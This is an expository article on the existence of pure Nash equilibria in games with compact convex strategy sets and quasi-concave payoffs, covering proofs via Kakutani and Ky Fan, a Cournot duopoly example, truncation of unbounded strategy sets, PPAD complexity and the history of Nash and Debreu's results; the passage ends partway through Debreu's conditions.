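# Existence of Nash equilibrium with compact convex strategy sets and concave payoffs, and the truncation of unbounded strategy sets

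## What does the existence theorem say, and what do its terms mean?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one player's choice depends on what other players choose. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a list of choices, one per player, from which no player gains by switching alone. Some games have no Nash equilibrium, so anyone who builds a model first needs to know whether theirs has one. An existence theorem shows that every game in a given class has at least one.

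One of the best-known existence theorems, which textbooks credit to Gerard Debreu, Irving Glicksberg and Ky Fan, covers games in which players choose from a continuous range, such as a quantity to produce or an amount of effort to spend. It guarantees an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. It also requires every player's range to be bounded, but many economic models have no upper limit. The usual way around this is truncation, which can go wrong. It involves showing that no player would go beyond some bound, applying the theorem to the bounded game, and using the resulting equilibrium as an equilibrium of the original game.

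### Players, strategies and payoffs

A game in strategic form consists of a finite set of players and, for each player i, a strategy set S_i and a payoff function u_i. *Game Theory Basics I* (Nachbar, 2023) explains this definition for beginners. Each player chooses a strategy without knowing what the others have chosen. A profile s lists one strategy per player, and s_{-i} is the list of strategies of everyone except i, so s can also be written as (s_i, s_{-i}).

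A duopoly, a market with two sellers, makes a good first example. Antoine Augustin Cournot described one mathematically in 1838, and the textbook chapter *Competition on Quantity* gives crude oil as the classic case, since producers there must fix their output before the price forms. Suppose that two firms make the same good, that neither can make more than 6 units, that each unit costs 3 to make, and that the price is 15 minus total output. Firm 1's strategy set is then [0,6], every number from 0 to 6 with both ends included. Its payoff is its profit:

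u_1(q_1, q_2) = (15 − q_1 − q_2)q_1 − 3q_1 = (12 − q_1 − q_2)q_1.

If firm 1 makes 5 units and firm 2 makes 3, the price is 7 and the firms earn profits of 20 and 12. Using profit as the payoff is an assumption. As Nachbar stresses, payoffs stand for whatever the players care about, and equating them with money rules out envy, altruism and dislike of risk.

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff available while the others' strategies stay fixed. B_i(s_{-i}) denotes the set of player i's best responses to the others' strategies, s_{-i}. If firm 2 makes 3 units, firm 1's profit is (9 − q_1)q_1, which is highest at q_1 = 4.5, so B_1(3) contains only 4.5. In other games the set contains several strategies. It can also be empty (KTH Royal Institute of Technology lecture slides, 2015), which causes much of the difficulty with unbounded strategy sets.

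A profile s is a pure Nash equilibrium if every player's strategy in it is a best response to the rest. In symbols, for every player i and every alternative t_i in S_i,

u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) ≥ u_i(t_i, s_{-i}).

"Pure" means that no player randomises. A player who randomises uses a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over S_i. Apt (2011), in *A Primer on Strategic Games*, gives examples of small games with one pure equilibrium, with two and with none. In Matching Pennies, the example with none, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. No pure equilibrium exists because the loser would always do better by showing the other side.

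### The mathematical terms

The theorem uses two terms for sets and two for functions. A fifth term, "concave", is included because concavity is often easier to check.

In finite dimensions, a set is compact if it is closed and bounded. A bounded set lies entirely within some finite distance of the origin, and a closed set contains every point its members approach. The interval [0,6] is compact. The half-line [0,∞), the set of all non-negative numbers, is closed but unbounded, so it is not compact. If a set is not closed, a best choice may not exist. For example, a firm that can produce any amount below 6, but not 6 itself, can always do better by producing slightly more if its profit rises with output.

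A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. On the real line the convex sets are the intervals, so [0,6] is convex. If a firm can only make whole units, its strategy set {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} is not convex, because it contains 2 and 3 but not 2.5. No finite set with more than one member is convex, for the same reason. The theorem therefore doesn't cover games with finite strategy sets, as Narahari (2012) points out in *Existence of Nash Equilibrium*. Matching Pennies is one such game.

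A function is continuous if its value never jumps, meaning that as the inputs approach a point, the value approaches the function's value at that point. For example, a firm's profit in the duopoly when it produces x and its rival produces nothing is x(12 − x), which is continuous. If the firm must also pay a fixed cost of 5 whenever it produces something, its profit is 0 at zero output but close to −5 at any tiny positive output, so the function is no longer continuous at 0. Reny (2020), in *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games*, lists this fixed-cost jump among several that are common in economics, along with the jump in a bidder's payoff when a losing bid becomes a winning one.

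A function f is concave if its value at a weighted average of two points is at least the same weighted average of its values. For every x and y, and every weight α between 0 and 1,

f(αx + (1 − α)y) ≥ αf(x) + (1 − α)f(y).

The profit function x(12 − x) is concave. For example, it equals 20 at x = 2 and 36 at x = 6, and its value at the midpoint x = 4 is 32, which is above the average of 28. The function x² is not concave, because it equals 0 at x = 0 and 4 at x = 2, but its value at the midpoint x = 1 is only 1, which is below the average of 2.

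Quasi-concavity is weaker than concavity. It requires only that, for any level a, the points where f(x) ≥ a form a convex set. On a line, this means the function never falls and then rises again. The function x² on [0,6] is not concave, but it is quasi-concave because it only rises. For instance, the points where it is at least 4 form the interval [2,6]. The function (x − 3)² on [0,6] is not quasi-concave, because it is at least 4 on [0,1] and [5,6] but not between them. Every concave function is quasi-concave, as *Existence of Quasi-Nash Equilibrium in Game with Discontinuous Payoff Functions* (Bula, 2024) notes, but the converse fails.

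### The statement

With these terms the theorem is short. Take a game with finitely many players, and suppose that for each player i:

1. S_i is a nonempty, compact and convex subset of a Euclidean space;
2. u_i is continuous in the whole profile s;
3. for every fixed s_{-i}, u_i is quasi-concave in s_i.

Then the game has a pure Nash equilibrium.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *14.122 Problem Set #3* gives the result in almost these words as an exercise for students to prove. The proof maps each strategy profile to the set of profiles that are best responses to it, then finds a profile that belongs to its own set. A Euclidean space consists of lists of real numbers of some fixed length, so a strategy may be one quantity or several, such as a price and an advertising budget.

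The second and third conditions differ in scope. Quasi-concavity, or concavity when a paper assumes that instead, is required only in a player's own strategy, with the rivals' strategies fixed. Firm 1's profit in the duopoly meets this requirement because it is concave in q_1 for each q_2. It doesn't need to be concave in the pair (q_1, q_2), and it isn't. The profit is 8 at (2,6) and 32 at (4,0), an average of 20, but only 18 at the midpoint (3,3).

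Continuity, by contrast, has to hold in all players' strategies jointly. Some short statements of the theorem are unclear on this point. Slides from UC Davis, for example, require each payoff to be "continuous and concave in" the player's own strategy, which a reader could take to mean continuity in that strategy alone. That weaker condition does not guarantee an equilibrium. Suppose two players each choose a number in [0,1]. Player 2's payoff is −(s_2 − s_1)², so player 2 does best by copying player 1. Player 1 loses the squared distance between s_1 and a target, which is 1 when s_2 is at most one half and 0 when s_2 is larger. Each payoff is continuous and concave in the player's own number. But if player 1 chooses 1, player 2 copies, and player 1 then prefers 0; if player 1 chooses 0, player 2 copies again, and player 1 prefers 1. No equilibrium exists, because player 1's payoff jumps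 as s_2 crosses one half.

### The duopoly with capacity limits

The duopoly satisfies all the theorem's conditions. It has two players, and each strategy set is [0,6], which is nonempty, compact and convex. Each profit function is a polynomial in q_1 and q_2, so it is continuous in the pair. Its second derivative in the firm's own output is −2 whatever the rival does, so it is concave in that output and therefore quasi-concave. The theorem therefore guarantees that a pure equilibrium exists, without any need to calculate best responses.

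Finding it takes a little algebra. Firm i's profit is (12 − q_i − q_j)q_i, where j is the rival. Its derivative in q_i is 12 − 2q_i − q_j, which is zero at

q_i = (12 − q_j)/2.

Since q_j lies between 0 and 6, this number lies between 3 and 6. The firm can therefore always produce this quantity, and because profit is concave in q_i, it is the unique best response. In equilibrium both firms follow the formula. Substituting firm 2's response into firm 1's gives q_1 = 3 + q_1/4, so q_1 = 4 and q_2 = 4. The price is 15 − 8 = 7, each unit earns 7 − 3 = 4, and each firm makes a profit of 16. As a check, if firm 2 makes 4 units, firm 1 earns 15 from making 3 units, 16 from making 4 and 15 from making 5.

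According to the UC Davis slides, each of n identical firms with unit cost c produces (a − c)/((n + 1)b) when the price is a − bQ at total output Q. In this example, that is again 12/3 = 4.

### What the theorem does not give

Solving the equations shows that the duopoly has exactly one equilibrium. The theorem guarantees only that there is at least one. Von Mouche and Quartieri (2015) divide uniqueness into existence (at least one equilibrium) and what they call semi-uniqueness (at most one), and semi-uniqueness needs its own assumptions.

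A coordination game in Blume's *Nash Equilibrium* shows how a game can have several equilibria. Two players each choose A or B. Both get 2 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Let each player's strategy be the probability of choosing A. Each strategy set is then the interval [0,1], and expected payoffs are linear in a player's own probability, so the theorem applies. The three equilibria are that both choose A for certain, both choose B for certain, or each chooses A with probability one third. A game can also have infinitely many equilibria. For example, if two players each choose a number in [0,1] and lose the squared distance between their numbers, every pair of equal numbers is an equilibrium. The version of the theorem in *Rethinking Arrow–Debreu* (2025) adds that the set of equilibria is compact, so the limit of any convergent sequence of equilibria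 is also an equilibrium.

The theorem also doesn't give a method for finding an equilibrium. Papadimitriou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Zampetakis (2022), in *The Computational Complexity of Multi-player Concave Games and Kakutani Fixed Points*, proved that finding even an approximate equilibrium of a concave game is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, and "complete" means that a fast method for this problem would yield a fast method for every problem in the class. The hardness remains even when each player's choices form a simple box and payoffs are strongly concave polynomials of fixed degree. The duopoly is a game of this kind but takes only two lines to solve, because the result concerns how the work grows as games get larger.

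Efficiency is a separate matter again. In the duopoly, if each firm made 3 units instead of 4, the price would be 9 and each would earn 18 instead of 16. They cannot hold that position as an equilibrium, because a firm whose rival makes 3 units does better with 4.5, which earns it 20.25. The University of Toronto's *Cournot's duopoly model*, teaching notes by Martin Osborne, makes the point for smooth profit functions in general: near the equilibrium there is always a region of outputs where both firms earn more. (Buyers, who are not players in this game, would pay 9 instead of 7.)

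The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a game that fails them may still have an equilibrium. Apt describes two vendors who each choose a point on a road between 0 and 100, excluding the endpoints, and sell to the customers closest to them. The strategy sets are not closed, and a vendor's sales can jump when it moves past its rival. The game still has exactly one equilibrium, in which both vendors choose 50.

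### When the capacity limit goes

The duopoly example relied on a limit of 6 units, which the usual model does not have. In *Competition on Quantity*, each firm may choose any non-negative quantity. Bula starts from the same strategy sets, [0,∞), and introduces a largest possible output K so that the existence theorem applies. Without K, the sets are still nonempty, closed and convex, and the profit formula is continuous and concave in a firm's own output. Boundedness is the only condition that fails, but without it the sets are not compact, so the theorem does not apply as stated.

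Without boundedness, an equilibrium may not exist. Apt describes a game in which each player names a natural number and receives that number as a payoff. If players can instead name any non-negative real number, the game meets every condition of the theorem except boundedness. It has no equilibrium, because a player can always get a higher payoff by naming a larger number. If the numbers are capped at 100, the game has an equilibrium in which everyone names 100.

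An equilibrium of a capped game may therefore exist only because of the cap. Von Mouche and Quartieri observe that, for oligopolies, existence follows easily when strategy sets are compact or when profit functions satisfy some other "compactness" condition. A model with unbounded strategy sets needs a condition of the second kind. In the duopoly, the pair (4,4) is well below the limit of 6, which is encouraging, but we still have to show that neither firm would want to produce more than 6 units if the limit were removed.

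## Why must an equilibrium exist under these conditions?

Two lines of algebra were enough to find the equilibrium of the duopoly with a limit of 6 units. Most games that meet the theorem's conditions have no simple formula for best responses, so a general proof shows that some profile must be a best response to itself, without solving for it.

### Equilibria as fixed points

A fixed point of a function f is a point x at which f(x) = x. In the duopoly, if firm 1 makes q units, firm 2's best response is (12 − q)/2, and firm 1's best response to that quantity is g(q) = 3 + q/4. Firm 1's equilibrium output is therefore a fixed point of g. We can show that g has a fixed point without solving g(q) = q. At q = 0, g(q) = 3 is greater than q, and at q = 6, g(q) = 4.5 is less than q. Since g is continuous, g(q) must equal q somewhere between 0 and 6.

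Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which Narahari dates to 1912, extends this to any finite number of dimensions. If K is a nonempty, compact and convex subset of a Euclidean space, every continuous function from K to itself has a fixed point. This would guarantee an equilibrium if every player always had exactly one best response and it varied continuously with the rivals' choices. Some games that meet the existence theorem's conditions lack this property. In Blume's coordination game, matching on A gives a payoff of 2 and matching on B gives 1, so a player whose rival chooses A with probability q expects 2q from A and 1 − q from B. The best response is B when q is below one third and A when q is above it. At exactly one third, every probability of choosing A is a best response. The best probability of choosing A therefore jumps from 0 to 1 as q passes one third, so no continuous function of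 q can give a best response everywhere.

The proof therefore uses a correspondence, a rule that assigns a set to each point. For a game with n players, let S be the set of all profiles, and let

B(s) = B_1(s_{-1}) × … × B_n(s_{-n}).

B(s) is the set of all profiles in which each player's strategy is a best response to s. A fixed point of the correspondence B is a profile s that belongs to B(s). Every player's strategy in such a profile is a best response to the other players' strategies, so s is a pure Nash equilibrium. The converse also holds, so the equilibria are exactly the fixed points of B.

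### Kakutani's theorem and the conditions it needs

Shizuo Kakutani extended Brouwer's theorem to correspondences in 1941. Let K be a nonempty, compact and convex subset of a Euclidean space, and let F assign to each point x of K a subset F(x) of K. If every F(x) is nonempty and convex, and F has a closed graph, then F has a fixed point. We still need to check that best responses have these properties.

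Player i has a best response to any rivals' strategies s_{-i} because S_i is nonempty and compact and u_i is continuous in i's own strategy. This follows from Weierstrass's theorem that a continuous function on a nonempty compact set has a maximum. To prove it here, take a sequence of strategies in S_i whose payoffs against s_{-i} approach the least upper bound of the payoffs available. Since S_i is compact, a subsequence converges to some strategy t_i in S_i, and since u_i is continuous, its payoffs converge to the payoff at t_i. The bound is therefore finite, and t_i reaches it. The argument fails in the game where each player names any non-negative number and receives it as a payoff, because the strategies 1, 2, 3 and so on bring ever higher payoffs but have no convergent subsequence.

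Convexity comes from quasi-concavity. Let M be the highest payoff available against s_{-i}. The best responses are the strategies with a payoff of at least M, so by quasi-concavity they form a convex set. Dutang (2013), in *Existence Theorems for Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*, writes the step as an inequality. If y_i and z_i are best responses and λ lies between 0 and 1, then

u_i(λy_i + (1 − λ)z_i, s_{-i}) ≥ min{u_i(y_i, s_{-i}), u_i(z_i, s_{-i})} = M.

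The weighted average is therefore a best response too. This step also uses the convexity of S_i, which ensures that the player can choose the average. Without quasi-concavity, the set of best responses can have a gap. For example, a player with payoff (x − 3)² on [0,6] has only two best responses, 0 and 6.

The closed graph takes a limit argument. Suppose that the profiles s^1, s^2, s^3, … converge to s, that t_i^m is a best response to s_{-i}^m for every m, and that the strategies t_i^m converge to t_i. We need to show that t_i is a best response to s_{-i}. Since S_i is closed, t_i belongs to it. Now pick any alternative r_i in S_i. For every m,

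u_i(t_i^m, s_{-i}^m) ≥ u_i(r_i, s_{-i}^m).

As m grows, continuity makes the left side converge to u_i(t_i, s_{-i}) and the right side converge to u_i(r_i, s_{-i}). An inequality of this kind survives in the limit, so

u_i(t_i, s_{-i}) ≥ u_i(r_i, s_{-i}).

Since r_i could be any strategy in S_i, t_i is a best response to s_{-i}.

The argument needs continuity in all strategies jointly, because the player's own strategy and the rivals' strategies both move on the left side. It fails for the previous section's game with no equilibrium, in which player 1's target drops from 1 to 0 once s_2 passes one half. As s_2 falls towards one half, player 1's best response stays at 0, but at one half it is 1, so the limit of the best responses is not a best response to the limit of s_2.

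The argument also relies on r_i being available at every m, which is true because S_i doesn't depend on the rivals' strategies. For generalized games, where a player's available strategies can depend on the rivals' strategies, Dutang uses Berge's maximum theorem, which requires that dependence to be continuous.

S is the product of finitely many nonempty, compact and convex sets, so it has the same three properties and lies in a Euclidean space. B(s) is a product of nonempty convex sets, so it is nonempty and convex. B has a closed graph because each B_i does and a sequence of profiles converges exactly when each player's strategies converge. Kakutani's theorem then gives a profile s that belongs to B(s), and this profile is a Nash equilibrium.

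In the duopoly, S is the square of pairs (q_1, q_2) with both outputs between 0 and 6. Each firm's profit has a maximum on [0,6], so best responses exist. Profit is strictly concave in the firm's own output, meaning that its graph has no flat stretch, so each set of best responses contains one quantity, and a single point is a convex set. B therefore contains only one pair at each profile:

B(q_1, q_2) = {((12 − q_2)/2, (12 − q_1)/2)}.

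For example, B takes (5,3) to (4.5, 3.5) and (0,0) to (6,6). If firm 2's output is 3.1, then 3.01, then 3.001, firm 1's best responses are 4.45, 4.495 and 4.4995. They converge to 4.5, the best response to 3, as they must if B has a closed graph. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that B takes some pair to itself, and solving for that pair gives (4,4).

Without the capacity limit, each firm still has a best response to anything its rival does, so the only step of the proof that fails is applying Kakutani's theorem, which requires S to be compact.

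### Why Kakutani's theorem is true

On an interval, a short argument proves the theorem and shows why each condition matters. Suppose F has a closed graph and assigns a nonempty convex subset of [0,6] to each point of [0,6]. Every point of F(0) is at least 0, and every point of F(6) is at most 6. We pick any point of F(3), where 3 is the midpoint. If it is at least 3, we keep the right half of the interval, and otherwise we keep the left half. Repeating this gives intervals that shrink to some point x. The value of F at each left end contains a point at or to the right of that end, and its value at each right end contains a point at or to the left. By compactness, we can pass to limits of these points, one at least x and the other at most x. Both limits belong to F(x) because the graph is closed, so x does too because F(x) is convex.

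Applied to g(q) = 3 + q/4, the procedure keeps [3,6], then [3,4.5], then [3.75,4.5], then [3.75,4.125], and closes in on 4.

In two or more dimensions, points have no left-to-right order, so the proof needs another way to show that a fixed point exists. Narahari proves Brouwer's theorem on a triangle with Sperner's lemma, a result about labels. Each point of the triangle has three non-negative coordinates that add up to 1. Suppose a continuous function f from the triangle to itself has no fixed point. Then f must lower at least one coordinate at every point, because it moves every point and the coordinates still add up to 1. Each point gets the label 1, 2 or 3 according to the first coordinate that f lowers.

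We now cut the triangle into many small triangles. The three corners of the big triangle have different labels, and each point on a side has the label of one of that side's two ends. By Sperner's lemma, the number of small triangles with all three labels is then odd, so at least one exists, however fine the cut. As the cuts become finer, some sequence of these triangles shrinks to a single point x. By continuity, f raises none of the three numbers at x. Since the numbers add up to 1 before and after f is applied, f leaves all of them unchanged, so x is a fixed point after all.

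Kakutani's theorem follows from Brouwer's by approximation. If each set F(x) is convex, continuous functions can approximate the graph of F arbitrarily closely. Each of these functions has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem, and a subsequence of these fixed points converges. Because F has a closed graph, the limit is a fixed point of F.

### A proof from the players' total gains

Another proof replaces best responses with a single function. Hukukane Nikaido and Kazuo Isoda introduced it in 1955. For two profiles x and y, let

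Ψ(x, y) = Σ_i [u_i(y_i, x_{-i}) − u_i(x)].

Each term is what player i would gain by switching from x_i to y_i while everyone else stays at x. Ψ adds up these separate gains, so it doesn't describe what happens if all the players switch together. If y = x, nobody switches, so Ψ(x, x) = 0.

A profile x is a Nash equilibrium exactly when Ψ(x, y) ≤ 0 for every y. If x is an equilibrium, no player gains by switching alone, so every term is at most 0. For the converse, suppose Ψ(x, y) ≤ 0 for every y, and choose a y that differs from x only in player i's strategy. All the other terms are zero, which leaves

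u_i(y_i, x_{-i}) − u_i(x) ≤ 0.

The same holds for every player and every alternative, so x is an equilibrium.

In the duopoly at x = (5,3), each firm can raise its profit by 0.25 by moving to its best response, so the largest possible value of Ψ(x, y) is 0.5. At x = (4,4), the formula reduces to

Ψ(x, y) = −(y_1 − 4)² − (y_2 − 4)²,

which is never positive.

Let V(x) be the total gain available at x, which is the largest value of Ψ(x, y) over all y. V is never negative, and it is zero exactly at the equilibria. Under the theorem's conditions V is continuous and S is compact, so V has a minimum, but this doesn't show that the minimum is zero. In Matching Pennies, if the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1, one player can always gain 2 by switching, so V equals 2 at all four pure profiles.

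Ky Fan's inequality fills this gap. László and Viorel (2014), in *Densely Defined Equilibrium Problems*, state it with the signs reversed. In the form that fits Ψ, it applies to a function φ(x, y) with x and y in a nonempty, compact and convex set K. Suppose that φ is continuous in x and quasi-concave in y, and that φ(x, x) ≤ 0 for every x. Then some x* in K satisfies φ(x*, y) ≤ 0 for every y. (Continuity in x is more than the inequality needs. It's enough that the value of φ never jumps up in the limit as x converges.)

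For each y, let G(y) be the set of all x with φ(x, y) ≤ 0. The proof shows that some point x* lies in every G(y). Continuity makes each G(y) closed. Any weighted average z of finitely many points y_1, …, y_k must lie in at least one of the sets G(y_1), …, G(y_k). If it didn't, φ(z, y_j) would be positive for every j, and quasi-concavity in y would make φ(z, z) positive as well, which contradicts the assumption that φ(z, z) ≤ 0. By a lemma of Knaster, Kuratowski and Mazurkiewicz, which Fan extended to infinite dimensions, closed subsets of a compact set with this covering property have a point in common, so x* exists.

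Applying the inequality to Ψ gives an equilibrium. Zhang, Chen and Yang (2023) take this route in *Nash's Existence Theorem for Non-Compact Strategy Sets*, using losses instead of payoffs. They assume that each player's loss is convex in that player's own strategy, which means that the payoff is concave in it. They need this assumption because Ψ is a sum. For fixed x, each term depends on a different player's y_i, and a sum of concave functions is concave, but a sum of quasi-concave functions may not be quasi-concave.

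Suppose two players each choose a number in [0,1] and each receives the square of their own number. Each payoff increases with the player's own choice, so it is quasi-concave in that choice, and both players choose 1 in equilibrium. But at x = (½, ½), Ψ(x, y) is ½ when y is (1,0) or (0,1), and 0 when y is their midpoint. Ψ is therefore not quasi-concave in y, and the covering property fails because (½, ½) belongs to neither G(1,0) nor G(0,1). Kakutani's theorem still applies to this game because it requires only that each player's own set of best responses be convex, so the proof through best responses is the more general of the two.

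### Why the proof needs a fixed-point theorem

One proof uses Kakutani's theorem, and the other uses an inequality that, according to Zhang and colleagues, is equivalent to Brouwer's theorem. A simple construction shows that any proof must rely on results this deep.

Let K be a nonempty, compact and convex subset of a Euclidean space, and let T be any continuous map from K to itself. Player 1 chooses x in K, player 2 chooses y in K, and their payoffs are

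u_1(x, y) = −|x − y|² and u_2(x, y) = −|y − T(x)|².

Player 1 wants to match y, and player 2 wants to match T(x). In *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) call this the standard "imitation game".

The game meets every condition of the existence theorem. Both payoffs are continuous because T is. For fixed y, u_1 is concave in x, and for fixed x, u_2 is concave in y because T(x) is then constant. The theorem doesn't require u_2 to be concave in x, so T can be any continuous map from K to itself. Player 1's only best response is x = y, and Player 2's is y = T(x), which is always available because T maps K to itself. An equilibrium therefore requires x = y = T(x), so x is a fixed point of T. Conversely, if x is a fixed point of T, the profile (x, x) gives both players a payoff of 0, the highest possible, so it is an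 equilibrium.

The existence theorem therefore implies Brouwer's theorem. Brouwer's theorem implies Kakutani's, which implies the existence theorem, so all three are equivalent in the sense that each follows from the others by a fairly short argument. An elementary proof of the existence theorem would thus give an elementary proof of Brouwer's theorem. Particular games can still have easy existence proofs, such as the duopoly, which needs only algebra.

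The construction also explains the previous section's example in which player 2 copies player 1 and player 1's target jumps from 1 to 0 at one half. That example is an imitation game with the roles swapped. The map that gives player 1's target has no fixed point, so the game has no equilibrium.

### How hard equilibria are to find

The halving procedure on the interval [0,6] locates a fixed point to within a millionth in 23 steps. Kakutani's theorem gives no comparably fast method when the number of dimensions d is large, since even a coarse grid with 10 points in each direction has 10^d points.

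An exact equilibrium may also be irrational. In the only equilibrium of the imitation game on [0,1] with T(x) = 1 − x², both players choose (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. The same happens in finite games with mixed strategies. *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* (2025) cites a three-player game with whole-number payoffs whose only equilibrium has irrational probabilities, and a four-player game whose only equilibrium can't be written even with roots of whole numbers. Most complexity results therefore concern approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than some small ε by switching.

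In the imitation game, an approximate equilibrium gives an approximate fixed point. If neither player can gain more than ε, then x is within √ε of y and y is within √ε of T(x), so x is within 2√ε of T(x). With ε = 0.0001, that distance is at most 0.02. A fast method for finding approximate equilibria would therefore also find approximate fixed points quickly.

Computer scientists place both problems in the class PPAD, short for "polynomial parity arguments on directed graphs". The Computational Complexity blog post *Finding Nash has Same Complexity as Finding Fixed Points* (2005) explains the class through a search on a huge network of nodes and arrows. Each node has at most one arrow in and at most one out. A short program, rather than a written list, defines the network by giving the neighbours of any node. The task is to start from a node with an arrow out but none in, and find another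 node where a path starts or ends.

Such a node must exist. A path that follows the arrows from the start can't return to a node it has already visited, because that node would then have two arrows coming in, or the start would have one. Since there are finitely many nodes, the path must end. But if each node's name has 100 binary digits, there are about 10^30 nodes, and the path may pass through a large share of them. PPAD contains the search problems that a fast translation can turn into this one. Finding the triangle that Sperner's lemma guarantees is one such problem, because one can walk from small triangle to small triangle through edges with labels 1 and 2 until the walk ends in a triangle with all three labels.

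Papadimitriou and colleagues, whose PPAD-completeness result for concave games was mentioned in the previous section, also proved that finding approximate fixed points in Kakutani's theorem is PPAD-complete. Their result for games holds even when the payoffs are strongly concave, meaning that they curve downwards at least as sharply as some fixed parabola. Each player then has a single best response that is easy to compute, so the difficulty lies in finding strategies that are best responses to each other. In the imitation game, for example, player 1 only has to copy y and player 2 only has to calculate T(x), but finding an equilibrium is as hard as finding a fixed point of T.

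*The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (2024) extends this PPAD-completeness result to strongly concave games in which a common constraint links the players' choices. For exact equilibria, the usual class is FIXP, which Etessami and Yannakakis introduced in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points* (2010) for exact fixed points of functions built from basic arithmetic. *PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions* (2023) identifies classes of concave games that always have an equilibrium with rational coordinates, and shows that finding one exactly is in PPAD.

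Finite games with mixed strategies are a special case of concave games, because a player's expected payoff is linear in that player's own probabilities. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved in 2005 that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete with four or more players. According to Computational Complexity, they expected the two-player problem to have a fast solution, but Chen and Deng proved in 2006 that it is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PPAD.

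Settling for a rough answer does not necessarily help. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, every profile is an approximate equilibrium with ε = 1. Known fast algorithms reach ε = 1 − 1/k for k players, which is 0.9 for ten players, and somewhat better values are possible, such as about 0.31 for two players. In *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that for any fixed ε below 1, such as 0.99, there is a fixed number of players for which no fast algorithm reaches it, provided that the path search behind PPAD takes nearly exponential time (the PPAD-ETH assumption).

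Nobody has proved that assumption, or even that PPAD problems have no fast solution, and the evidence for it is indirect. For example, *PPAD is as Hard as LWE and Iterated Squaring* (2022) links the difficulty of PPAD to two problems that cryptographers use because they believe them to be hard. In 2026, preprints by OpenAI and by Anthropic's model Claude reported refutations of a better-known relative of PPAD-ETH, the exponential time hypothesis for the logic problem 3-SAT. Deng and colleagues note that the reported speedups do not directly contradict PPAD-ETH, because its original wording allows for speedups of that size.

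A natural response is to look for a weaker kind of equilibrium, such as a correlated equilibrium. Here a mediator draws a profile at random and privately recommends to each player their part of it, and no player gains by deviating. In a finite game with a complete table of payoffs, a computer can find a correlated equilibrium quickly. Anagnostides and colleagues used the imitation game to show that this advantage can disappear in concave games. A player who wants to be close to a random point does best to choose its average. Player 1's recommended x is therefore an average of values of y, and each of these is an average of values of T(x). The recommended points form what they call a fixed set, a finite set in which every point is a weighted average of the images of points in the set.

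Finding an approximate fixed set is PPAD-hard when the set must be small relative to the accuracy required. With about 1/ε points the problem is easy, because applying T repeatedly produces such a set. Finding correlated equilibria that use a limited number of profiles is also PPAD-hard, even with two players whose payoffs are quadratic in their own strategies.

They also proved a bound that doesn't depend on any assumption about PPAD. If an algorithm can get information about the game only by querying payoffs at chosen profiles, the number of queries it needs in the worst case grows almost exponentially with the dimension of the strategy sets. The bound also applies to pure Nash equilibria, because a pure Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium that puts all its probability on a single profile.

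## What did Debreu, Glicksberg and Fan each prove?

The existence theorem is usually named after Debreu, Glicksberg and Fan, who published separate papers in 1952. Debreu's paper covers a wider class of games than the theorem, Glicksberg's equilibrium result concerns players who randomise, and Fan's paper is about fixed points and minimax problems. All three papers followed John Nash's existence theorem for finite games.

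### Nash's theorem for finite games

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, considered games in which each player has finitely many pure strategies and may randomise among them. A player with three pure strategies chooses three non-negative probabilities that add up to 1, so the set of mixed strategies is a triangle. With more pure strategies it is a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle. These sets are compact and convex. Expected payoffs are linear in a player's own probabilities, so the best responses form convex sets with a closed graph, and Kakutani's theorem gives an equilibrium. Nash thanked David Gale for suggesting Kakutani's theorem.

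A year later, Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, gave a proof that needs only Brouwer's theorem. It uses a continuous rule for adjusting probabilities. For each pure strategy a of player i, let g_i(a) be what the player would gain by switching to a, or zero if the switch brings no gain. The rule changes the probability p_i(a) to

p_i′(a) = (p_i(a) + g_i(a)) / (1 + Σ_b g_i(b)).

The division keeps the probabilities summing to 1. In Matching Pennies with a stake of 1, suppose both players are certain to show heads. The loser would gain 2 by showing tails, so the rule lowers the loser's probability of heads from 1 to 1/3 and raises the probability of tails from 0 to 2/3.

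By Brouwer's theorem, the rule leaves some profile unchanged, and no player can gain by switching from it. A player's expected payoff is an average over the pure strategies in use, so at least one of these, a, has a payoff no higher than the average, and g_i(a) = 0. If any other pure strategy offered a gain, the division would lower the probability of a, and the profile would change. In Matching Pennies, both players show heads with probability one half in the unchanged profile.

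Nash's theorem doesn't cover the duopoly, in which a firm can choose any number from 0 to 6.

### Debreu's social system

Debreu (1952), in *A Social Equilibrium Existence Theorem*, allowed continuous ranges of actions and let each player's options depend on what the others do. Dasgupta and Maskin (2015), in *Debreu's social equilibrium existence theorem*, illustrate this dependence with a supermarket shopper. Her budget limits which baskets she can choose, and what she can afford depends on her employer's choices and on prices.

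Debreu called his model a social system. Economists now call it a generalized game or an abstract economy, the term that Debreu and Arrow (1954), in *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, used when they applied it to markets. Player i has a strategy set S_i as before, but once the others have chosen s_{-i}, player i must choose from a nonempty compact subset A_i(s_{-i}) of S_i. A profile s is an equilibrium if, for every player i, s_i belongs to A_i(s_{-i}) and

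u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) ≥ u_i(t_i, s_{-i}) for every t_i in A_i(s_{-i}).

An ordinary game is the special case in which A_i(s_{-i}) is always the whole of S_i.

For example, suppose the two firms in the duopoly share a pipeline that carries 6 units in total. If firm 2 ships q_2, firm 1 must choose from [0, 6 − q_2]. Without the capacity limit, its best output would be 6 − q_2/2, which is at least 6 − q_2, so it uses all the remaining capacity. Firm 2 does the same. Every pair of outputs that adds up to 6 is therefore an equilibrium. At (3,3) each firm earns 18, and at (5,1) they earn 30 and 6. With separate limits of 6 units each, the only equilibrium was (4,4).

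Debreu's theorem guarantees an equilibrium if, for every player i:

1. S_i is a contractible polyhedron;
2. the graph of A_i is closed;
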